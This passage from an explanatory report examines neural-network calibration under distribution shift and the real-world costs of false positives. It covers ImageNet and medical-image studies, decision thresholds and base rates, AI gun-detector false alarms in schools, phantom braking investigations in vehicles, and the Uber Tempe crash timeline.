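Applying 19 kinds of corruption at five severities produced 95 of the shifted versions. As severity increased, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones, although accuracy fell for both. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original, ECE also rose for the older networks, by 0.016 to 0.051, and fell for the newer ones, by 0.022 to 0.037.

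A shift can lower the newer networks' ECE by making them less accurate, if their confidence was too low to begin with. Suppose a newer network is 86% accurate with an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these to 74% and 72%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 because accuracy falls more than confidence. An older network that starts at 80% accuracy and 84% confidence, and loses the same amounts, ends up at 68% and 79%, so its gap grows from 4 points to 11.

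The different starting points are only part of the explanation. Hekler and colleagues found that confidence also rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones. Under severe shift, the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer ones ended up close to calibrated or slightly overconfident, except for ConvNeXt, which stayed underconfident.

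On ImageNet-A, the last and hardest shifted set, ECE rose sharply for the older networks, stayed stable for the newer ones and fell slightly for ConvNeXt. The comparison is somewhat biased against ResNet because ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet had misclassified them.

### When recalibration backfires

Recalibration, which adjusts a network's confidence after training, worked very well for the newer networks on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. Two methods more flexible than temperature scaling did even better across all six families.

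Hekler and colleagues found that, under severe shift, recalibration left some of the newer networks worse calibrated than they were without it. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, and all the other recalibration methods also made EVA worse at these levels. Recalibration already harmed EVA on ImageNet-V2, whereas it helped ConvNeXt there and harmed it only on ImageNet-A.

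The cause is probably the same underconfidence that had protected these networks. Recalibration on ordinary photographs raises their confidence to match their accuracy. In the example above, it would raise the newer network's confidence from 77% to 86%. If a shift then lowers accuracy to 74% and confidence by 5 points as before, the network is overconfident by 7 points, with 81% confidence. Without recalibration, its confidence would be 72%, or 2 points below its accuracy.

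Recalibration lowers the older networks' confidence, which is still the right adjustment under distribution shift. It improved the calibration of ResNet and ViT on ImageNet-V2 and, to a lesser extent, on the harder ImageNet-A, but had little effect on Swin. The newer networks still had lower ECE after recalibration.

Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with a simple recalibration method such as temperature scaling. That is reasonable if the network will be used on images similar to those used for recalibration. But if severe shifts are likely and confident errors would be harmful, their results are a reason to consider leaving ConvNeXt underconfident.

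### Medical images give a different ranking

The ImageNet results did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues took ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on four sets of medical images.

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |
| Close-up photographs of skin | 10,015 | Seven kinds of lesion |
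| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four diagnoses |

The two CNNs were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four sets. Hekler and colleagues suggest that CNNs are better suited to the local textures and fine details in medical images, but did not test this explanation. The CNNs' higher accuracy may account for part of the difference in calibration.

They then applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin photographs, including some specific to dermatology, such as black corners. This time ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including newer ones such as ConvNeXt and BEiT, which had behaved unusually on ImageNet.

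The skin photographs also show that the most robust network need not be the best calibrated. BEiT was the most robust, since it lost the least accuracy under corruption and its ECE rose the least. But ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy on the corrupted images.

### Does good calibration predict robustness?

If weak robustness and overconfidence had a common cause, a network's calibration on ordinary images might predict how well it would perform on corrupted ones. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested this with three CNN designs on CIFAR-10 in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained many versions of each design, varying settings such as the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay, then checked whether measures taken on the training data predicted which versions would lose the most accuracy between the training images and corrupted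 test images.

They scored each prediction with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and near 0 if they are unrelated. For measures of calibration and confidence, the average correlation was 0.355 for the Network in Network design, 0.092 for a 32-layer ResNet and 0.044 for a three-layer CNN. If there are no ties, these correlations correspond to ranking about 68%, 55% and 52% of pairs correctly. These measures therefore had modest predictive value for Network in Network and almost none for the other two designs.

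Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one version from each of 26 groups. They scored each choice from 0, for the version that lost the least accuracy, to 1, for the version that lost the most.

| Method of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.132 |
| Accuracy on held-out ordinary images | 0.178 |
| Training loss | 0.195 |
| ECE | 0.206 |
| ECE after removing the effect of training loss and error | 0.307 |
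| Random choice | 0.394 |

ECE did much better than chance but no better than accuracy or training loss, which are simpler to measure. Much of its advantage over chance disappeared once Nakai and colleagues controlled for training loss and error rate. This is some evidence that calibration adds little information of its own, but the result depends on which versions were included. The main analysis used only those with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit the researchers had not set in advance, and some comparisons reversed without this limit.

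That limit also makes choosing by ECE a poor test of overconfidence. ECE cannot exceed the average cross-entropy loss, so every eligible version had an ECE of at most 0.01 on its training images. Because these networks classified nearly all of those images correctly, their small ECE mostly reflected confidence slightly below 1. Choosing the lowest ECE therefore tended to favour the network most confident on its training images. Whether calibration on held-out images would predict robustness better remains open.

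### Correlation or cause

Adversarial training was a deliberate change to Grabinski and colleagues' networks, so it probably lowered the confidence of their wrong answers. But it changes more than robustness, and networks can have low confidence without being robust. Two of the architectures, one that normalises its internal features and one that combines three pretrained networks, had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. The versions without it got every image wrong under a strong attack, so robustness cannot explain their low confidence.

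Accuracy is one possible confounder. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and a less accurate network may be less confident in all its predictions. Some pairs of networks have nearly equal accuracy, including one in which the robust network scored 89.02% and the ordinary network 89.01%. Comparing only such pairs would be more informative than averaging over all pairs. In the comparison above from Sournac and colleagues' experiment, the two networks had similar accuracy, and the more robust network's confidence was no more useful. However, both had undergone adversarial training, so the experiment did not test whether some robustness is better than none.

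Pretraining could also make a network both more robust and less overconfident. Hekler and colleagues attribute the newer networks' good calibration under shift on ImageNet mainly to their training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images. The results on skin photographs support this, because the same designs lost their advantage on these images, which were unlike those used for pretraining. But pretraining on a larger collection cannot be sufficient, because ViT had it too and still behaved like the other older networks.

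Other parts of the training recipe may explain the difference, and label smoothing is a plausible candidate. It lowers the target softmax value for the correct class, which is normally 1. With 1,000 classes and a typical setting of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The network matches these targets when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by about 9.1, and any larger gap raises the loss. Label smoothing therefore limits how far training enlarges the logits, whether or not the network has become more robust. Hekler and colleagues did not separate the effects of design, pretraining and regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting), and say that doing so would take large-scale training experiments.

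Comparing different images within one network avoids several of these problems. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measured the smallest change to each image that would alter the network's answer. According to Grabinski and colleagues, the paper found that the network was badly calibrated on the images easiest to attack. Differences in design, pretraining or label smoothing cannot explain this, because the network is the same throughout. Differences in accuracy could still explain it, because images that are easy to attack lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a network is more likely to be wrong even without an attack.

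## When does a false positive become expensive?

The experiments so far count errors but don't measure their consequences. A false report of smoke might take up ten seconds of a fire watcher's time, or it might send a helicopter up a mountain. A confidence score that is high enough to justify a quick check can be too low to justify sending a helicopter.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a detector reports an object, and p is the true chance that the object is there. Acting on the report costs C_false if nothing is there. Waiting costs C_miss if something is. (Both are extra costs compared with the right choice, which counts as zero.) On average:

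cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_false

cost of waiting = p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss. Adding p × C_false to both sides and rearranging gives the rule:

act when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, it is 0.2.

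The rule depends on the true chance that an object is present, but a system has only the network's confidence. Suppose a false positive costs 4, a miss costs 1, and the network reports an object with a confidence of 0.95. If the true chance is also 0.95, acting costs 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 on average and waiting costs 0.95, so the system should act. But if the true chance is only 0.6, acting costs 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and waiting costs 0.6. Acting on the network's confidence then adds an average of 1.0 per case, equal to the cost of a miss.

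Overconfidence leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold for acting lies between the true chance and the score. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the threshold is low, so a moderately inflated score rarely matters. For example, if the threshold is 0.2, a score of 0.95 does no damage when the true chance is 0.6, because the system should act either way. A score has to be very wrong to cross a low threshold by mistake, but this can happen when the target is rare.

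### Rare targets

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, so 100 of them contain the target. It raises an alarm in 90% of the cases with a target (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 95% of the cases without one (its specificity).

| | Target present | Target absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

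Only 90 of the 585 alarms (15%) are real. The detector gives a false alarm on just 5% of empty cases, but empty cases outnumber targets 99 to 1. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of real alarms only to 17%. For half of the alarms to be real at the present sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.1%.

The same detector looks very different at other base rates.

| Base rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
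|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

A test on equal numbers of targets and empty cases would therefore poorly predict how often the alarms will be right in use. This does not by itself make the detector overconfident, since a network could in principle assign an accurate confidence of 0.15 to a typical alarm. Overconfidence arises when the network learned its confidence from data with a different mix of targets and empty cases.

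### A score learned on balanced data

When targets are rare, a training set with a realistic share of them may contain hardly any, so engineers often collect a more even mixture of images with and without the target. Suppose half of the training images contain the target, and the network is perfectly calibrated on new images with the same split. A confidence of 0.95 then means the odds are 19 to 1 that the target is present.

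In the balanced set, the odds before looking at the image were 1 to 1, so the image supplies the whole factor of 19. At a base rate of 1%, the odds before looking are 1 to 99:

odds after looking = 19 × (1 ÷ 99) = 0.192

chance = 0.192 ÷ (1 + 0.192) = 0.16

A score of 0.95 now means about a 16% chance that a target is present. This figure holds if only the proportions of targets and empty scenes have changed, and both look the same as they did in training. New backgrounds or a dirty lens could make the score even less reliable.

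When positives are rarer in use than in the test set, the distribution has shifted even though no single image looks unusual. A network with an ECE of zero on its balanced test set can then be badly overconfident in use, without overfitting or losing robustness to corrupted images. Njieutcheu Tassi's chain of causes leaves out this source of confident false positives.

Someone who knows the base rate can correct for it. In a two-class network, the gap between the logits is the logarithm of the odds, so they can subtract log(99), about 4.6, from the gap in favour of the target. With costs of 4 and 1, the system should then act only if the original score exceeds 0.9975, instead of 0.8.

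But the correction assumes that the score was accurate on balanced data. If only 60% of the predictions scored at 0.95 were right on that data, the chance that such a prediction is right at a 1% base rate is 1.5%, not 16%. Inflated logits can also outweigh the correction. A logit gap of 14.4, the median that *ADS-C* gives for CIFAR-10, would still leave a two-class network with a confidence of 0.9999 after the correction. Both faults need correcting, and a threshold close to 1 leaves little room for error in either.

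### Misses can still cost more

A detector can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. The one in the example catches 90 of the 100 targets, all of which would otherwise be missed, and raises 495 false alarms. It is therefore worth using if a miss is more than 5.5 times (495/90) as bad as a false alarm. The threshold rule gives the same answer, because a ratio of 5.5 puts the threshold at 15%, which is the share of alarms that are real.

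In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, a paper on which classes a CNN tends to confuse, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) judge that missing a malignant tumour or a pedestrian is generally worse than a false alarm about one. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement, and a false alarm that makes a car brake suddenly in front of a lorry could be an exception.

School gun detectors are an extreme case. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one student and wounding others. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, the school had an AI gun detector from Omnilert. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that an injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but did not identify the handgun before the first shots. The suit also alleges that Omnilert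 failed to explain how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has established these claims.

A lower threshold would not necessarily have caught the gun at Antioch, which CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* describes as hidden. Accepting more false alarms can help a system detect guns that are poorly visible on camera, but it doesn't help when the gun is completely out of view.

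### The Baltimore County case

Nine months after the Antioch shooting, Omnilert's software raised a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's school board had approved a contract with the company in August 2023, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023). By spring 2024 the district had installed the system in all 165 of its schools.

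The software searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that resemble guns. Omnilert's staff check whatever passes a set threshold and forward some of it to the district. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, trained school safety staff then either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody acts. Principals and other staff also receive the alert.

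On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting outside Kenwood High with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had a packet of Doritos. The table combines the school officials' timeline, which The Banner published, with the dispatch time that the students allege in a later lawsuit. The dispatch time comes from IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

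| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Safety staff review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police dispatch officers (alleged) |
| 7:23 pm | Officers arrive |

Allen told a local television station that officers pointed a gun at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him, and that he wondered whether he was about to die, according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. The officers found no weapon. Allen and his three friends sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers on 17 November 2026. They allege that at least six police cars came and that officers handcuffed and searched all four. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* instead reports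 that police detained all four but searched only one.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why armed police had responded to a cancelled alert. According to The Banner's account of its findings, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Anyone who zooms in on a phone can overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

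The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but the investigators could not confirm this because nobody gave them attendance logs. They recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone view them in the same app, and holding training twice a year. One of the students' lawyers told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that the principal had overridden the cancellation. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it properly before drawing their guns.

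Explanations for the original error also differ. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* (2025). The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an unidentified item extending slightly beyond the fingers, and not to the packet alone. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from people looking at the image afterwards. Rerunning the detector on copies of the image with the packet or the hand altered would test them better.

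Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that racial bias contributed. The inspector general found no bias because the software analyzes moving objects, not race or gender. But a detector can have a higher false-alarm rate for some groups of students even without any information about their race. Only a comparison of error rates between groups could show whether this one does.

### What the 90% score can and cannot show

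The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. No court has tested this claim, and the public reports do not establish what the score measured or whether it was calibrated. They also do not identify the detector's architecture, so it may not be a CNN.

The district's alert figures cast doubt on the score. Matthews reports that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags required notifying the police.

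Suppose that scores of 90% were calibrated, so that nine in ten of those alerts showed a real gun, and that every real gun required a call to the police. Alerts with that score could then have made up at most about 1.1% of those forwarded, because 90% of any larger share would exceed the 1% limit. So either such scores were very rare or they were much too high. (A third possibility is that some alerts showed real guns that needed no call, such as a police officer's own pistol.)

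The students put the false-positive rate at more than 99%, citing the same investigation. Matthews points out that an alert that did not require police was not necessarily a mistake. Some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. The threshold rule supports sending these images for review, but it has to be applied again before sending police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm is 1 for an unnecessary review, 1,000 for an unnecessary armed response and 10,000 for an undetected gun. Reviewing an image is then worthwhile if the chance of a gun is above about 0.01%, while sending police requires a chance above about 9%. A true chance of 90% would justify both, but a chance below 1%, which is nearer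 the record of the forwarded alerts, would justify only the review.

At Kenwood, people looked at the picture, recognised that there was no gun and overruled the software within two minutes. Police still came because the original alert kept circulating after the cancellation. The case is therefore good evidence that a false positive can have serious consequences, but weak evidence that a high confidence score caused them. It is unclear whether the principal or the officers even saw the score.

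### When people stop responding to alarms

False alarms can also make people less willing to respond to later alarms, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Suppose the staff in the earlier example grow tired of the 495 false alarms and start ignoring half of all alarms, without knowing which are real. They now act on 45 targets instead of 90, so misses rise from 10 to 55 although the network has not changed.

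A more sensitive detector can lead staff to act on fewer targets, because extra false alarms can make them ignore more alarms. If the detector finds 90% of targets and staff respond to 90% of alarms, they act on 81% of targets. If engineers lower the threshold so that the detector finds 95% of targets, but the extra false alarms reduce the response rate to 60%, staff act on only 57%. Estimates of the harm from false alarms should therefore include the real alarms that staff ignore because of them.

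One of the students' lawyers told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. The Banner reports that the county has 9,500 cameras, so at that rate an average camera would produce one false alarm about every 26 months. A school with a single camera might hardly notice, but the people who receive alerts from the whole district would deal with more than 4,000 false alarms a year.

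There is little direct evidence that false alarms lead people to abandon gun detectors. Direct Message News' *AI mistook a Doritos bag for a gun* (2026) briefly mentions that a Pennsylvania school switched off a rival system because it flagged binders and water bottles. The report is second-hand, covers only one school, and describes a decision to disable a system rather than a gradual loss of attention to alarms.

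Baltimore County is an exception to this pattern, because after two years and thousands of alerts, safety staff still checked the one from Kenwood within two minutes. The principal took it more seriously than they did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* links to a report of another false alert the following month, this time at Parkville High, after which the school moved students. The district still stood by the system in November 2026, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

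After the search at Kenwood, one police officer told the students that "AI is not the best", according to the lawsuit as reported in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. But by the time the software's alert reached the police, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, passed on by a school officer. Responders who have learned to distrust the software's alerts may still trust one that comes through a person.

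## What do they cost in robots and vehicles?

At Kenwood High School, staff had time to look at the picture and cancel the alert. A car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres every second, so its software often has to decide whether to brake before anyone can check the detection. If the object isn't there, the harm depends mostly on how hard the car brakes and how close the traffic behind it is.

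### From detection to braking

Other steps usually come between a single wrong detection and the brakes. One of the most detailed public descriptions of these steps is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. It carried eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

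The table follows the stages of Uber's system. The last column lists general ways to stop a false positive, not all of which Uber used.

| Stage | What happens | How to stop a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software finds an object and classifies it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" | Reject low scores, or require two kinds of sensor to agree |
| Tracking | It links detections over time to work out speed and heading | Drop objects that appear only briefly |
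| Path prediction | It estimates where the object will go | Ignore objects that will stay out of the vehicle's way |
| Planning | It changes the vehicle's speed or steering | Slow down gently, or wait for confirmation before braking hard |
| Supervision | A person watches the road | Override the system |

A false positive with a high confidence score passes a threshold at the first stage. Later stages can still reject it despite its score if the object disappears or lies outside the lane.

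Tracking works best against brief errors. Suppose a detector reports a phantom object in 1% of frames, and the braking system reacts only to objects that appear in three frames in a row. If the errors were independent, a given run of three frames would produce a false alarm one time in a million. But a shadow or a poster looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a network that mistakes it for an obstacle once is likely to do so again. Waiting for three frames also delays braking. At ten frames per second, the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, during which a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres.

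### Confident mistakes in street scenes

Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, measured how confident a CNN's false positives are on driving data. They trained Inception V3 to classify objects as cars, cyclists or pedestrians, using objects cropped from street scenes in two public datasets, KITTI and Lyft Level 5. One version of the network used camera images, and another used depth maps made from lidar measurements. They also tested both versions on classes missing from the training data, such as trams, trucks and trees.

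An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2022), gives these results for ordinary softmax scores.

| Data | False-positive rate | Average confidence of false positives | Average confidence on untrained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, camera | 1.60% | 0.853 | 0.983 |
| KITTI, lidar | 2.73% | 0.874 | 0.970 |
| Lyft, camera | 2.40% | 0.939 | 0.996 |
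| Lyft, lidar | 2.17% | 0.914 | 0.996 |

False positives were rare but had high confidence scores. On Lyft's camera images, their scores averaged 0.939. Since no score can exceed 1, at least 69% of them must have scored above 0.8, and a threshold of 0.8 would have let those through. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the figures don't include any extra errors caused by new weather or new roads.

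Every picture in the test contained an object, so a false positive meant that the network had chosen the wrong class, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist, not that it had detected an obstacle where there was none. A car should brake for either a pedestrian or a cyclist, but the mistake could lead it to mispredict where the person will go next.

The scores on untrained classes are less alarming than they look, because 4,519 of the 4,786 such objects in KITTI were vans, trucks or trams. Calling a van a "car" with a confidence of 0.98 counts as an error in the test but would rarely cause a bad decision on the road. Only 45 of the objects were trees or lampposts, which are closer to what people mean by a phantom obstacle. The overall average of 0.983 is almost no evidence of how those 45 scored, because they could all have received the lowest possible score if the other objects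 averaged about 0.989.

Melotti and colleagues also tried to lower the scores without retraining the network. They recorded how often each class produced logits of a given size on the training images, then used those frequencies in place of softmax. On KITTI's camera images, one version of the method cut the average confidence of false positives from 0.853 to 0.359. The F-score, which combines false positives and misses into one measure of accuracy, fell from 95.9% to 95.1%. An average of 0.359 is close to the lowest possible confidence, which is 0.333 when all three classes score equally. The lower scores are useful only if correct answers keep clearly higher ones. The paper plots the scores of correct answers but does not give their average.

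The network's output did not control a vehicle, so the experiment cannot show the consequences of any of these errors. The best public evidence of consequences comes from accident and defect investigations.

### Tesla: thousands of reports and no recorded crashes

In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers had complained of phantom braking, in which the car slows suddenly on a clear road. NHTSA's closing document for case PE22002, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and, after removing duplicates, 25,900 incidents in all. It lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything.

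The complaints concerned cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The investigation did not cover automatic emergency braking, which is a separate system in these cars. A car at highway speed typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers described sunny weather with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. NHTSA concluded that the braking did not reduce the distance to the vehicles behind enough to cause a collision.

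In mid-2021 Tesla stopped using radar alongside its cameras and began to rely on cameras alone. The regulator found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched this change. The change could plausibly have contributed to false detections, because a shadow can look like an object to a camera but does not reflect radar waves, so radar data could have been used to reject the detection. But the evidence for this is mainly the timing. The closing document gives no braking rates for the cars before and after the change, and does not describe the neural networks involved.

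Tesla released software updates aimed at the braking problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, but it is hard to say how much of the decline the updates caused. NHTSA had received 314 complaints by the day it opened the case. If the yearly counts refer to the same kind of complaint, about 800 more arrived between then and the end of 2023, mostly after the updates. Some of those drivers may have been describing older events, and NHTSA notes that complaints rose and fell with publicity. Drivers may also have grown used to the braking and stopped reporting it.

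A smaller Tesla case has a clearer link to neural networks. According to Tesla's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company released new software on 23 October 2021 and began to receive reports of false collision warnings and emergency braking the next morning. The update had broken the communication between two computer chips when the car woke from a low-power mode, so the neural networks that process video ran irregularly. When other vehicles were nearby, the networks sometimes gave objects a negative velocity, and the emergency braking system reacted to these readings. Tesla began to distribute a fix two days after the faulty release and recalled 11,704 cars, with no known crashes.

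The networks' output was wrong in this case because they were running on a faulty computer system, not because of overfitting, scarce data or an unfamiliar scene. Better calibration in the laboratory would not have prevented the error.

### Trucks: fewer reports and more crashes

The record for Daimler's trucks is much worse. In May 2023 the regulator began to investigate false emergency braking in Freightliner and Western Star trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. It upgraded the case in October 2025 to an engineering analysis, EA25006, which covers an estimated 250,000 trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports, including 24 of crashes, 13 of injuries and one of a fatal incident. All of these are reports that "may relate" to the alleged defect. (The document's summary table gives one fatal incident but zero deaths, without explaining the difference.)

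A third investigation, of Honda's CR-V and Accord, also concerned emergency braking. It covered about 3 million vehicles by April 2024 (Carrier Management, 2024), and NHTSA gives the same counts of crashes and injuries.

| | Tesla | Honda | Daimler |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that braked | Cruise control and driver assistance | Emergency braking | Emergency braking |
| Vehicles | 695,000 | About 3 million | About 250,000 |
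| Reports | 25,900 | 2,876 | 347 |
| Crashes | 0 | 47 | 24 |
| Injury incidents | 0 | 93 | 13 |

About 7% of the Daimler reports involved a crash, compared with 1.6% for Honda and none for Tesla. Part of the difference may come from reporting habits, since a haulage company might not report a brief jolt but would report a crash. The braking also differs, because emergency systems can brake much harder than cruise control. Honda's injury incidents outnumber its crashes, so hard braking can evidently hurt people even without a crash.

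Daimler told the regulator that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. That can be true even though some activations ended in crashes, because the worst activations can be much more severe than the typical one.

The trucks came with four braking systems. Three were versions of Detroit Assurance and had similar failure rates. The fourth, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims on trucks of the same models and years. This comparison is more informative than one between Tesla and Daimler because it holds the type of truck fixed. It suggests that much of the problem lies in the braking system rather than the roads or drivers, unless the companies that chose OnGuard also used their trucks differently.

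The opening document doesn't describe the sensors or the software. In April 2026 NHTSA asked Daimler for details in a letter, *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026). Its questions cover most of the places where a system could filter out a false positive. NHTSA asked how the system identifies false tracks, what thresholds trigger each stage of braking, and whether a driver must release the accelerator and press it again to override the brakes. It also asked about misaligned sensors and interference from other vehicles' radars, which suggests that it suspects radar. Neither document establishes that a CNN was involved.

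Daimler's answers were originally due on 8 June 2026. In a later notice, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 13 July for two of the most important questions, on what caused the false braking and how Daimler had tried to prevent false positives during development. The investigation appears to be still open, and it does not seem to have led to a recall.

### Braking without cause has many causes

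The term "phantom braking" describes what the driver experiences, whatever fault caused it. In November 2026, for example, the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks whose radar software failed to save its settings, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. The software then used a default position for the radar, further to the left than the real one, so a stationary or slow vehicle in the left lane could appear to be in the truck's path.

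The radar detected a real object in the left lane. The fault was in a stored number, so this was not a CNN error, and changing a network's training or confidence would not fix it. Paccar had received eight reports and eight warranty claims by 4 November and knew of no injuries. It estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the fault.

Cruise's robotaxis braked hard for a different mix of reasons. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three reports of vehicles running into the back of a Cruise car after it braked suddenly. It found 7,632 hard-braking events, according to *Cruise Driverless Car Recall Closes Sudden Braking Investigation*. In its recall filing, Cruise gave three causes: the software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle following closely behind, the sensors could lose precision when that vehicle was very near, or the software could respond wrongly to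 a perceived risk ahead. Only the last resembles a false positive in the road ahead, and even then the software could be misjudging the risk from a real object.

Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis in August 2024, and NHTSA closed its investigation that month, according to the agency's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024). Hard braking became less common after software updates, but these changed perception, prediction and planning together, as ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reports. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much of the hard braking came from false detections.

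Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to the regulator, studied more than 200 crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, Waymo and Zoox between December 2021 and November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that another vehicle struck the driverless car from behind in nearly half of them, about twice the share among human drivers. It also reports her estimate that about half of the crashes involved detections of objects that did not exist, while 10% involved a failure to detect something.

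If that is right, false positives caused about five times as many of these crashes as missed objects did. But a rear-end crash does not show why the car in front braked. It may have braked for an object that wasn't there, misjudged a real one, or stopped correctly but more abruptly than the driver behind expected. Uber's test vehicles had a similar pattern before the Tempe crash. In 25 of their 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car, and the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false detections.

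A driverless car can have a high share of rear-end crashes and still be safer overall than a human driver. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American insurers' research institute, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. False braking may still cause some of the remaining crashes, but evidently not enough to cancel the benefit of a driver that is never drunk or sleepy.

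### Tempe: the cost of distrusting an alarm

Every filter against false positives can also delay or block the response to a real obstacle. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's test SUV struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. According to the NTSB's reconstruction from the vehicle's data, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

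| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
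| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

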